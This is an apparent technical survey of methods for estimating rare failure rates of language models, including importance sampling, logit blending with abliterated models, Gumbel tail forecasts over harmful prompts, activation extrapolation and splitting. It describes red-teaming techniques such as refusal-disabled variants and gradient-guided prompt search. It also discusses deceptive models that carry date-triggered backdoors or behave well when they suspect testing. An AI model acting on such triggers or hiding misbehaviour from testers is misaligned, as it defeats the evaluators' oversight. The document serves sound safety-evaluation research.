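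Steering toward compliance has a similar limitation. It makes failures more common if they happen because the model didn't refuse, but it may have little effect on how often other failures occur, such as a dangerous error in a reply to a harmless question or sabotage by a model that appears cooperative. To sample those more often, a tester would need a proposal designed for that kind of failure.

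The tester can't detect under-coverage from the proposal's own samples, so any check needs replies from another source. Yang and colleagues warn that the measured effective sample size can stay high while whole groups of failures are missing. Similarly, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it by a sample size that doesn't depend on the models, even if the true error is still large.

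Capping the weights by drawing a tenth of the replies from the target model would change little either, because the largest weight in the example above is only 4. Using several altered copies that fail in different ways would help more. For example, if a second copy often refused and then helped, combining the two with the balance heuristic would make both kinds of failure common in the sample. But the tester first has to think of the second kind of failure, or find an example through red-teaming or in the logs of real use.

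## Extrapolating from conditions where failures are common

Extrapolation avoids the uneven weights that make importance sampling impractical for long replies. The tester fits a trend to data from conditions where failures are common and extends it to the conditions of interest. If the trend changes between those conditions and the ones of interest, the estimate is biased, and more runs under the original conditions won't correct it.

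Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from an unsafe model to a safer one on the same prompt. Jones and colleagues instead use a single model and extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one.

### Logit Path Extrapolation

A language model's next-token probabilities come from scores called logits. Pernice and Aranguri's method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the logits of the target model with those of a less safe variant:

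blended logit = λ × target model's logit + (1 − λ) × variant's logit.

At λ = 1 the blend is the target model, and at λ = 0 it is the variant. At each step, both models process the text so far, and the software draws the next token from the blend.

For one harmful prompt, the procedure is:

1. Start at λ = 0.95 and move toward the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 replies from each blend, until at least half of them comply.
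2. Move back toward the target model, drawing up to 100 replies from each blend, until a blend produces no compliant replies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against λ.
4. Extend the line to λ = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The variant was an "abliterated" copy, with the internal direction associated with refusal disabled. The prompts came from a set of 200 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the prompts that the model never complied with in 100 runs and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. They then tested whether each method could distinguish the two groups using far fewer runs.

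They scored the methods by AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks the failing group above the other. With 10 runs per blend for the search and 100 for the fit, extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with 28 times fewer runs. With other settings, it needed up to 30 times fewer. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the abliterated copy itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

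AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. A ranking test also puts plain sampling at a disadvantage. A prompt that fails once in 50,000 runs has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 10,000 runs, which would tie it with prompts that never fail. Extrapolation gives nearly every prompt a different score, so it can rank them well even if the scores are poor estimates of the probabilities. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier prompts, and it is unknown how much extrapolation saves when estimating q(x) to a given accuracy.

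Compute also falls by less than the number of runs, because each token from a blend requires a step of both models. If the models are the same size, 30 times fewer runs means about 15 times less compute.

### Why the trend might be straight

Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line by observation and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. A simple case suggests why it might hold approximately. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and only two tokens are possible, one for each outcome. Blending the logits then blends the log-odds of compliance in the same proportions, so the log-odds are exactly linear in λ. When compliance is rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the log rate is nearly linear too.

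Near 50% compliance, the odds and the probability differ by a factor of two, and the log rate is flatter than the log-odds. The fit includes these points, so its line can be too shallow. Suppose the variant complies 99% of the time and the target model once in a million. Compliance falls to half at λ = 0.25 and to about 1% at λ = 0.5. A straight line through the exact log rates for the six blends in this range puts the target's rate at about 4 in a million, four times too high. Fitting the log-odds would give the right answer here.

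Random error matters more. In this example, the blend at λ = 0.5 produces about one compliant reply in 100. If it produced two by chance, the estimate would rise almost fourfold, because the line extends over another four orders of magnitude. Stopping at the first blend without any compliant replies also biases the estimate upward. The next blend, at λ = 0.55, has a true rate of 0.4%, but it enters the fit only if at least one of its 100 replies complies, which makes its measured rate at least 1%.

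Real replies have many tokens and can be harmful in many ways. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful replies, and each probability changes with λ in its own way. As λ approaches 1, the target model, replies that the variant favors become rarer and replies that the target model favors become more common. If the replies that become more common make up enough of the total, the failure rate stops falling in a straight line and levels off or even rises near λ = 1.

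### When the variant fails differently

A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's write-up raised this problem with an example about insults. The target model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The unsafe variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the blend moves toward the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so extending the line back to the target model gives an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

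A tester would not detect the error from blends with measurable failure rates, because those points lie close to the expected line. Suppose the variant says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" once in a billion. "Buffoon" then overtakes "numbskull" only at about λ = 0.9, where each occurs about four times in a million.

The commenter suggested combining the models differently, by capping how many times more likely the blend can make any token than the target model does. With a cap of 2, no event in a 100-token reply could become more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. A tester could then train the unsafe model to cause failures within the cap. This training would favor insults that the target model already tends to use, whereas under ordinary logit blending it could raise the score of "numbskull" until the target model's own scores had little effect.

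In their reply, the authors welcomed the idea but described it as closer to importance sampling, because it constructs a distribution to sample from. That classification is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. As the commenter acknowledged, nobody knows whether failure rates would follow a straight line under a cap. The idea has the same under-coverage problem as importance sampling with an altered copy, but importance sampling would at least be correct on average.

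### Replacing the line with weights

The straight line could be replaced by importance weights between neighboring blends. Let Bₖ(y) be the probability that blend k writes the reply y, and rₖ its failure rate. Then

rₖ₊₁/rₖ = the average of Bₖ₊₁(y)/Bₖ(y) over blend k's failures.

Neighboring blends are similar, so these weights vary much less than weights taken directly between the variant and the target model. Multiplying the ratios gives the target model's failure rate without assuming any particular trend.

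Calculating the weights would take almost no extra compute, because sampling from a blend already requires both models' logits at every token, and a tester can use these to calculate the reply's probability under any other blend. But the blends closest to the target model produce almost no failures. In the one-in-a-million example, a tester with 100 replies per blend would stop seeing failures at about λ = 0.5 and would have to reweight across the remaining half of the path in one step. Alternatively, the tester could use a sampling method that keeps producing failures as they become rarer.

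No published study appears to have tried this with blends of a safe and an unsafe model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories produces ones that are very hard to read. They defined a series of distributions that favor extreme readability scores more and more strongly, instead of blending in a second model.

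To sample from each distribution, they repeatedly cut a story at some point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that keeps the samples in the right proportions. They started each run with a weak preference for extreme scores and strengthened it in ten stages. They then pooled the samples with 200,000 ordinary stories using MBAR, a weighting method from computational chemistry. MBAR uses the balance heuristic, which counts each distribution in proportion to its share of the samples. They knew the probabilities under each distribution only up to a scaling constant, which they had to estimate. Blended logits wouldn't need this estimate, because the software makes the token probabilities add up to 1 at every token.

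Dorman and colleagues generated over 400 million tokens, about as many as in a comparison using plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Some of their tail estimates changed by almost their own size when they doubled the number of rewriting steps, so they consider the tail estimates reliable only to within an order of magnitude. They also point out that the method needs a score that changes smoothly, which a judge that marks nearly every reply as harmless doesn't provide. A series of blends would make failures more common without needing such a score.

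### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A tester may be able to estimate the prompt-level failure probability q(x) for 1,000 prompts, while users will send millions. Jones and colleagues aim to forecast how high q(x) will be for the worst prompt in a deployment of n prompts. Their target is the level that q(x) exceeds for one prompt in n.

They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the sample grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. They convert each probability into a score,

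ψ = −log(−log q),

which rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as q goes from 0 to 1. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, a Gumbel-type tail means that

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score,

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

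Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log q by the same fraction. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in 10,000. Then −log q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which means it is multiplied by two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | −log q | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
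|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail partly by analogy. A language model's average log loss falls as a power law with more training, and they suggest that searching through more prompts is a similar kind of optimization. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but confirming that a given model has one requires measurements.

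### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. For most tests, q was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate.

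Gumbel forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on evaluations of 100 to 1,000, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The simpler method of fitting a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

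For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each prompt. This chance depends on all the prompts, not just the worst. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast this risk for up to 500,000 prompts, they were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

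The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful reply, because the same information can be worded in many ways. A smaller test therefore measured how often full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a key ingredient or step, with 100 to 500 replies sampled for each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no other prompt would be worse than the worst one in the evaluation set gave an average error of a factor of three. But the highest probabilities in this test were large enough to measure with a few hundred replies, which left much less room for error than the fixed sentences did.

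The forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to write many prompts with a cheaper model or fewer with a more expensive one. The test compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model to predict which model would find the most dangerous prompt within a fixed budget. They were correct in 63% of 223 settings, a modest improvement over the 54% from always choosing the more common winner. The errors were concentrated where the wrong choice made little difference, and the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

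### Rare kinds of prompts

A later test on real user prompts gave less favorable results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 for Qwen3-0.6B, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

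They separate the error into three parts:

- **Noise in the highest scores.** Even with a perfectly straight tail, the few highest scores in an evaluation set vary by chance. With the usual way of assigning ranks to them, this tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why most of the errors that Jones and colleagues found were in that direction.
- **Curvature.** If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low. If it is lighter, the forecast is too high. Scores with a normal distribution, for example, have a lighter tail, although the curvature matters less as the evaluation set grows.
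- **A missing kind of prompt.** If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation set, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

An evaluation set can miss a kind of prompt entirely, which is the prompt-level version of the "buffoon" problem. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a jailbreak format that always works, an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten. A line fitted to the other prompts could not predict those failures.

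Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. Ordinary safety training may not reduce this error, because lowering every score in proportion leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, their training reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The improvement on the toxic prompts was much smaller, at a median factor of 3.3 for Qwen3-0.6B. Only developers willing to alter the model can use the method.

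They prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because importance sampling deliberately produces many failures, which could be dangerous if the model can act in the real world. Logit Path Extrapolation has the same problem, since it also relies on making failures common.

### Forecasts for unseen prompts

The tail forecast requires accurate values of q(x) for the most dangerous prompts in the evaluation set. With 100 replies per prompt, the lowest nonzero rate a tester can observe is 1%. To reduce the sampling required, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst and using importance sampling for the rest.

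Angell and colleagues did a limited version of this with their estimates from steered copies. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 Grok-3 paraphrases to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. They then used the formula from the first section, 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, to forecast the chance that the worst of n deployment prompts would exceed a threshold τ, taking F(τ) from the evaluation set. The forecasts matched the deployment set well at several thresholds.

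This was a much easier test than forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 90,000, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues also didn't fit a tail, so their formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation set, however large n is.

Almost all of the "unseen" deployment prompts were also rewordings of queries in the evaluation set, since with a random division, the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a query land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500. The task wasn't trivial, because rewording matters so much, but the test can't show how well the forecast would work for new topics or new kinds of attack. A stricter test would keep all the paraphrases of a query in the same set and fit a Gumbel tail to the importance-sampling estimates. Nobody appears to have published one.

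## Methods for when no suitable cheap model exists

Prompt filters, importance weights and trend lines all need a model that fails often enough for testers to observe the failures, and sometimes no such model is available. A smaller model from the same family may lack an ability that the failure requires, so its recall is zero however many times the tester runs it. The failure may also depend on a trigger that no test prompt has contained, in which case an altered copy of the target model is unlikely to show it either.

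Two kinds of methods remain. One estimates the probability of a failure from the target model's internal activations, without needing the model to produce the failure. The other starts from ordinary outputs and moves toward the failure in steps by keeping the outputs closest to failing. Iterative Unalignment also needs no examples of the failure, but it requires retraining a copy of the target model.

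### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argues for the first kind in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). It notes that testers usually look for inputs that make a model misbehave, but may not find them even when they exist. Attackers may search harder than the testers did, and ordinary users may accidentally enter inputs the testers never considered. A capable model might also behave well whenever it suspects a test.

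*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 and behaves normally until then. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might detect that other details don't fit and treat the input as a test. To see the failure, the tester would have to write a document convincing enough for the model to treat the year as 2032.

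Estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to turn its input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but if the hashes behave like random numbers, the probability of each one is 1/2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

For a real model, the tester would look for internal structure that could lead to a failure. The Alignment Research Center imagines an action that counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The tester can measure how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs without seeing all 20 active together.

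In the 2032 example, the tester also no longer has to supply one convincing document. They can leave doubtful details, such as the name of the president, blank and fill them in at random. As long as some combination would convince the model, the failure has a positive probability under this distribution. Hilton suggests that an estimator might find, for example, three neurons that each respond to a different clue and together set off the bad behavior, even if nobody knows which document would activate all three.

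The weakness of modeling a network layer by layer is the assumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't capture how the function depends on the input treats the answers as independent coin flips, so it estimates a 50% probability of a match. Partly because of this problem, the center considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, although it uses the approach to explain the idea.

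No general method is both fast and accurate. Even counting how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula is believed to be infeasible for large formulas, so the center aims for reasonable guesses. One of its examples is a formula with five variables and three conditions. A random assignment satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of (7/8)³, or about 67%, that all three are satisfied, while the exact answer is 62.5%.

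A rough estimate could still be useful, because a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately should do so far more often than a model that could only cause it by accident. But the center acknowledges that a deceptive model may cause harm only after an event that the testers' distribution doesn't include, as in AISI's example in the first section.

### The first experiment

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on the benchmark of small transformers described in the first section. The models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and code. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Each token was drawn independently, so any prompt's probability was easy to calculate.

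A "failure" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. For most combinations of model and distribution, the experiments used 256 such tokens, all too rare for plain sampling to measure within the budget of 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the token and then reweight them, as in importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each prompt token separately. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x in position i, the proposal uses a probability proportional to

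pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) approximates how much that token, in that position, raises the score (logit) of the output token. The tester gets this approximation from the model's gradients, and T controls how strongly the proposal favors helpful tokens.

ITGIS can miss outputs that depend on combinations of tokens, such as one that becomes likely only when the last two prompt tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. It takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time, and uses gradients to suggest replacements, as some automated jailbreak attacks do. A rule for accepting or rejecting each replacement makes the walk visit prompts in the right proportions.

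The other two methods are forms of *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary prompts and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the failure region. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the output token's logit and the highest logit. The more complex one is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), explained below.

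The table converts their mean squared errors in log probability into typical error factors. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
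| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Searching for prompts worked best, and both kinds of method beat plain sampling. ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. But even MHIS was typically off by a factor of five on the largest model. Its error ranged, depending on the distribution, from a factor of about 3 on one fixed prompt format to about 11 on random fragments of Python names.

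These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. A tester who doesn't know any of the true probabilities can't make this adjustment.

The setting was also far from real failures. If a single output token were dangerous, a developer could block it. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and the failures that matter usually take many tokens or many actions.

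### Turning n activations into n² candidates

QLD uses the last set of activations before the model converts them into logits, a list of 512 numbers in these models. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n ordinary prompts and record the activations.
2. Shift and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model choose the output token. Its direction is the easiest route to the failure.
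4. Split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of combinations that would produce the output token.

With 65,536 prompts, the last step covers about 4.3 billion combinations, but the tester doesn't have to check them one by one. For any given b, the values of a that produce the token form a single interval, so the tester can sort the a's once and then look up how many fall inside the interval for each b. The computing time therefore grows only slightly faster than n.

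Recombining helps only if both parts contribute to the failure. Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables, and the failure has a probability of one in a billion. If the failure depends on a alone, recombining adds nothing, and the tester needs about a billion prompts to see it. If it depends equally on a and b, the tester needs about 32,000 prompts (the square root of a billion). If b counts twice as much as a, the tester needs about 100,000.

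Rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. For example, the model might produce large values of a only when b is small, and QLD would then count combinations that never occur. Wu and Hilton found that using many more prompts improved QLD only up to a point, and that it remained less accurate than the search methods. The remaining error therefore came from the false assumption of independence.

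They are still more interested in activation extrapolation than in search. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from a search, this means training the model on the bad prompts the search found, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on activations could reduce failures that no search can find.

### Work since 2024 and the matching sampling principle

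The center has since moved to simpler networks, where it can prove results. Hilton describes a single-layer network with normally distributed inputs, where the task is to estimate the probability that every output is positive. The researchers' algorithm goes through the outputs one at a time and updates a polynomial approximation of the distribution. Its estimates improve faster with more computation than those from plain sampling, both in theory and in their tests.

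*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a later algorithm by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues for wide networks with several layers and random weights. The algorithm approximates how the activations are distributed at each layer, and it can beat sampling even for some low-probability events.

A conjecture that the center calls the *matching sampling principle* motivates this work. It says that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, the algorithm has to work from the network's structure, and can't assume that what happened in one sample will happen in others unless it has identified the reason. The intuition is that sampling searches without using the structure, so a method that uses it should do no worse.

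Unlike random networks, which have almost no structure to understand, a trained model has a great deal, and the algorithm would have to find and use all of it. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has shown the principle to hold for realistic language models.

The conjecture also allows the algorithm to receive advice that points out hidden structure. The algorithm needs this advice because a model can contain a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behavior, that no efficient method can detect from the weights alone. A tester worried about an unknown trigger does not have this advice, and obtaining it is still a research goal. The Alignment Research Center hopes to do so by building the estimate alongside the model, starting from an estimate for a random network and updating it with the information that training uses.

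*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) says that more advanced samplers might have beaten its own search methods, but that the team didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. Other groups have since worked on two of the samplers the paper names, splitting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

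*Splitting* estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event's probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester only has to measure probabilities of about 10%.

Suppose a score measures how close a reply comes to being a failure. The tester can then proceed as follows:

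1. Draw 1,000 prompts, run the target model on each, and score the replies.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 replies reach.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again. Reject any change that takes the score below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the original prompt distribution.
4. Set a new threshold at the top tenth of this set, and repeat until the threshold reaches the level that counts as a failure.

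Six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs, because each new set keeps 100 prompts from the previous one. If the prompts in each set were independent, each stage would contribute a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The total would be 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. A one-in-a-billion event needs three more stages, which brings the total to 8,200 runs and the relative error to 28%. In practice the errors are larger, because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

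Like the story-rewriting method in the previous section, splitting requires the score to rise before the failure occurs. It would fail on the 2032 model, whose replies look normal until the trigger is complete. Splitting can also lead to under-coverage, because the tester discards prompts that score low in the early stages, even if they could have led to a different kind of failure.

Text is also hard to change gradually, because replacing one word can change the whole meaning of a prompt. To get around this, researchers have varied the model's activations or a list of numbers that determines the prompt.

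### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies splitting to the activations that QLD uses. They first fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts. The score is the output token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the failure occurs when the score reaches zero. At each stage, they keep the activations with the highest scores, copy them, and move the copies in small steps that favor values common under the fitted distribution.

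The method fits a Student-t distribution to each coordinate, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. In the researchers' tuning tests, normal distributions gave a median loss about five times as high. The choice matters because splitting estimates the probability of failure under the fitted distribution. If the tail of that distribution is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however many steps the tester runs. The researchers traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts to this problem.

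Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models, prompts and token probabilities. When errors in either direction counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The two search methods often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so they gave estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu counted these zeros without correcting them, which helps explain why the search methods did worse than in the original experiment.

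Even so, the estimates were rough. The spread of the errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the estimator. The reference values are uncertain too, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in the four billion reference runs, which gives a relative error of 48%.

GA-AMLS and QLD work only with activations, which may not correspond to any possible prompt, so they could also assign a positive probability to a failure that can't happen. GA-AMLS also treats the coordinates as independent when it fits the distribution, so it relies on a version of QLD's assumption.

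### RareTrap

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to models that they can access only by sending prompts and reading replies. Their method, RareTrap, represents each prompt by 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a small model, where each token has its own position. Rounding each point to the nearest token gives the prompt. The tester can change a prompt gradually by making small changes to the 200 numbers.

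The small model provides only its tokens and their positions. It never answers a prompt, so its failures don't have to resemble the target model's. The target model can also use a different tokenizer.

They estimated the probability of two kinds of waste, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost entirely. Both have a natural score that rises gradually, which suits splitting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the stages were:

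| Set of prompts | Reply length reached | Share of the set that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 878 tokens | 10% |
| Second | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| Third | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| Fourth | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives a probability of 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would produce about one such reply. If the prompts in each set were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 runs to match it. Because the prompts are related, the actual reduction in runs is smaller. For GPT-5.4, the estimated probability was 1.3%, high enough that plain sampling would have worked nearly as well.

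Eshra and colleagues report that RareTrap can estimate these probabilities with as few as 200 runs, but it stops at 200 only when at least 20 of those runs are failures. It then estimates the probability by counting the failures, which is plain sampling. This happened in 16 of their 40 tests on open models. The rarer events took 1,900 to 3,700 runs.

In the four test configurations where plain sampling was also run for comparison, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval each time. The paper does not claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than those plain sampling could check.

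A bigger limitation is that the probabilities apply to prompts that are nothing like ordinary requests, because the procedure chooses tokens by their position in the embedding space, without regard to meaning. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. On the same prompts, Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens every time, which is little evidence of how it answers real questions.

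Replacing the small model changes the prompt distribution and therefore the resulting probability. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a very long reply was 55% with prompts based on its own embeddings and 0.9% with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under identical conditions, not as estimates of how often these replies occur in deployment.

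### Rewriting the end of a reply

When the prompt is fixed and the failure comes from the target model's own sampling, a tester can vary the reply instead, as Dorman and colleagues did in the story-rewriting experiment described in the previous section.

The rule for accepting a new ending is simple. Let φ be the readability score and c the strength of the preference for high scores. The samples should follow a distribution proportional to P(y) × exp(cφ(y)), where P(y) is the model's own probability of writing the story. If all the stories have the same length, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

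exp(c × (φ(new) − φ(old))).

P(y) drops out because the model generates both endings, so it already proposes each one with the probability P assigns to it. The tester therefore doesn't need the model's token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues conclude that outsiders could use the method through an ordinary API, although the API must let the model continue a partly written reply.

The readability formula used to score the stories treats long words and long sentences as difficult. In the most extreme stories it found, the model repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in the name "Trurururu", which the formula counted as an extremely long word. The model gave some of these stories a high probability, even though nothing like them appeared in its training data. A tester who uses a judge's score in the same way may mostly find outputs that the judge scores incorrectly.

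Ordinary sampling could confirm the estimates only for common scores. The 4.2 million ordinary stories contained few or no extreme scores, so there was no known value to check the far-tail estimates against.

### Predicting failure from an unfinished reply

Unlike splitting, *twisted sequential Monte Carlo* ranks replies before they are finished, which avoids spending compute on replies that are already unlikely to fail. The tester generates many replies in parallel, and at intervals drops the ones that look unlikely to end in failure and copies the ones that look more likely to. The procedure tracks weights so that the final estimate remains unbiased.

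A reply is hard to judge before it is finished. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* does this with a learned "twist" function. In rare-event estimation, the ideal twist function ψ gives the probability that a partial reply will end in failure. If replies that begin with "Sure" fail 1% of the time and replies that begin with "I'm sorry" fail once in a million, then "Sure" should get 10,000 times as much weight as "I'm sorry".

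With an exact ψ, the tester could choose each token with probability

P(next token) × ψ(text with the token) / ψ(text without it).

This is the ideal proposal from the section on altered copies, built one token at a time. In practice the twist function is only approximate, and dropping and copying replies corrects some of its errors. Training the twist function also requires examples of the failure, and ordinary samples contain almost none if the failure occurs once in a million replies. That may be one reason a version of the method did slightly worse than plain sampling in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

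Adding levels could help, since the function could be trained first on moderately rare outputs and then on the rarer ones that the improved sampler produces. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026), by Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu and colleagues, combines the two ideas. Eshra and colleagues group this method with others for rare events caused by the model's random sampling on a given prompt. Any version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that uses the formula above needs the target model's token probabilities, which rules out most closed models.

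### What each test required and reached

The tests with known probabilities used very small models and single-token events, while the tests on frontier models covered probabilities only down to about two in 10,000. None used a judge's verdict that an output was harmful.

| Method | Access needed | Rarest events tested | Were the true probabilities known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Weights, for gradients, and the exact probability of each prompt | 1 in 1 billion | Yes, from four billion runs per distribution |
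| QLD | Final activations and output weights | 1 in 1 billion | Yes, the same values |
| GA-AMLS | Final activations and output weights | 1 in 1 billion | Yes, the same values |
| RareTrap | Prompts and replies only | About 2 in 10,000 | Checked by plain sampling in four configurations |
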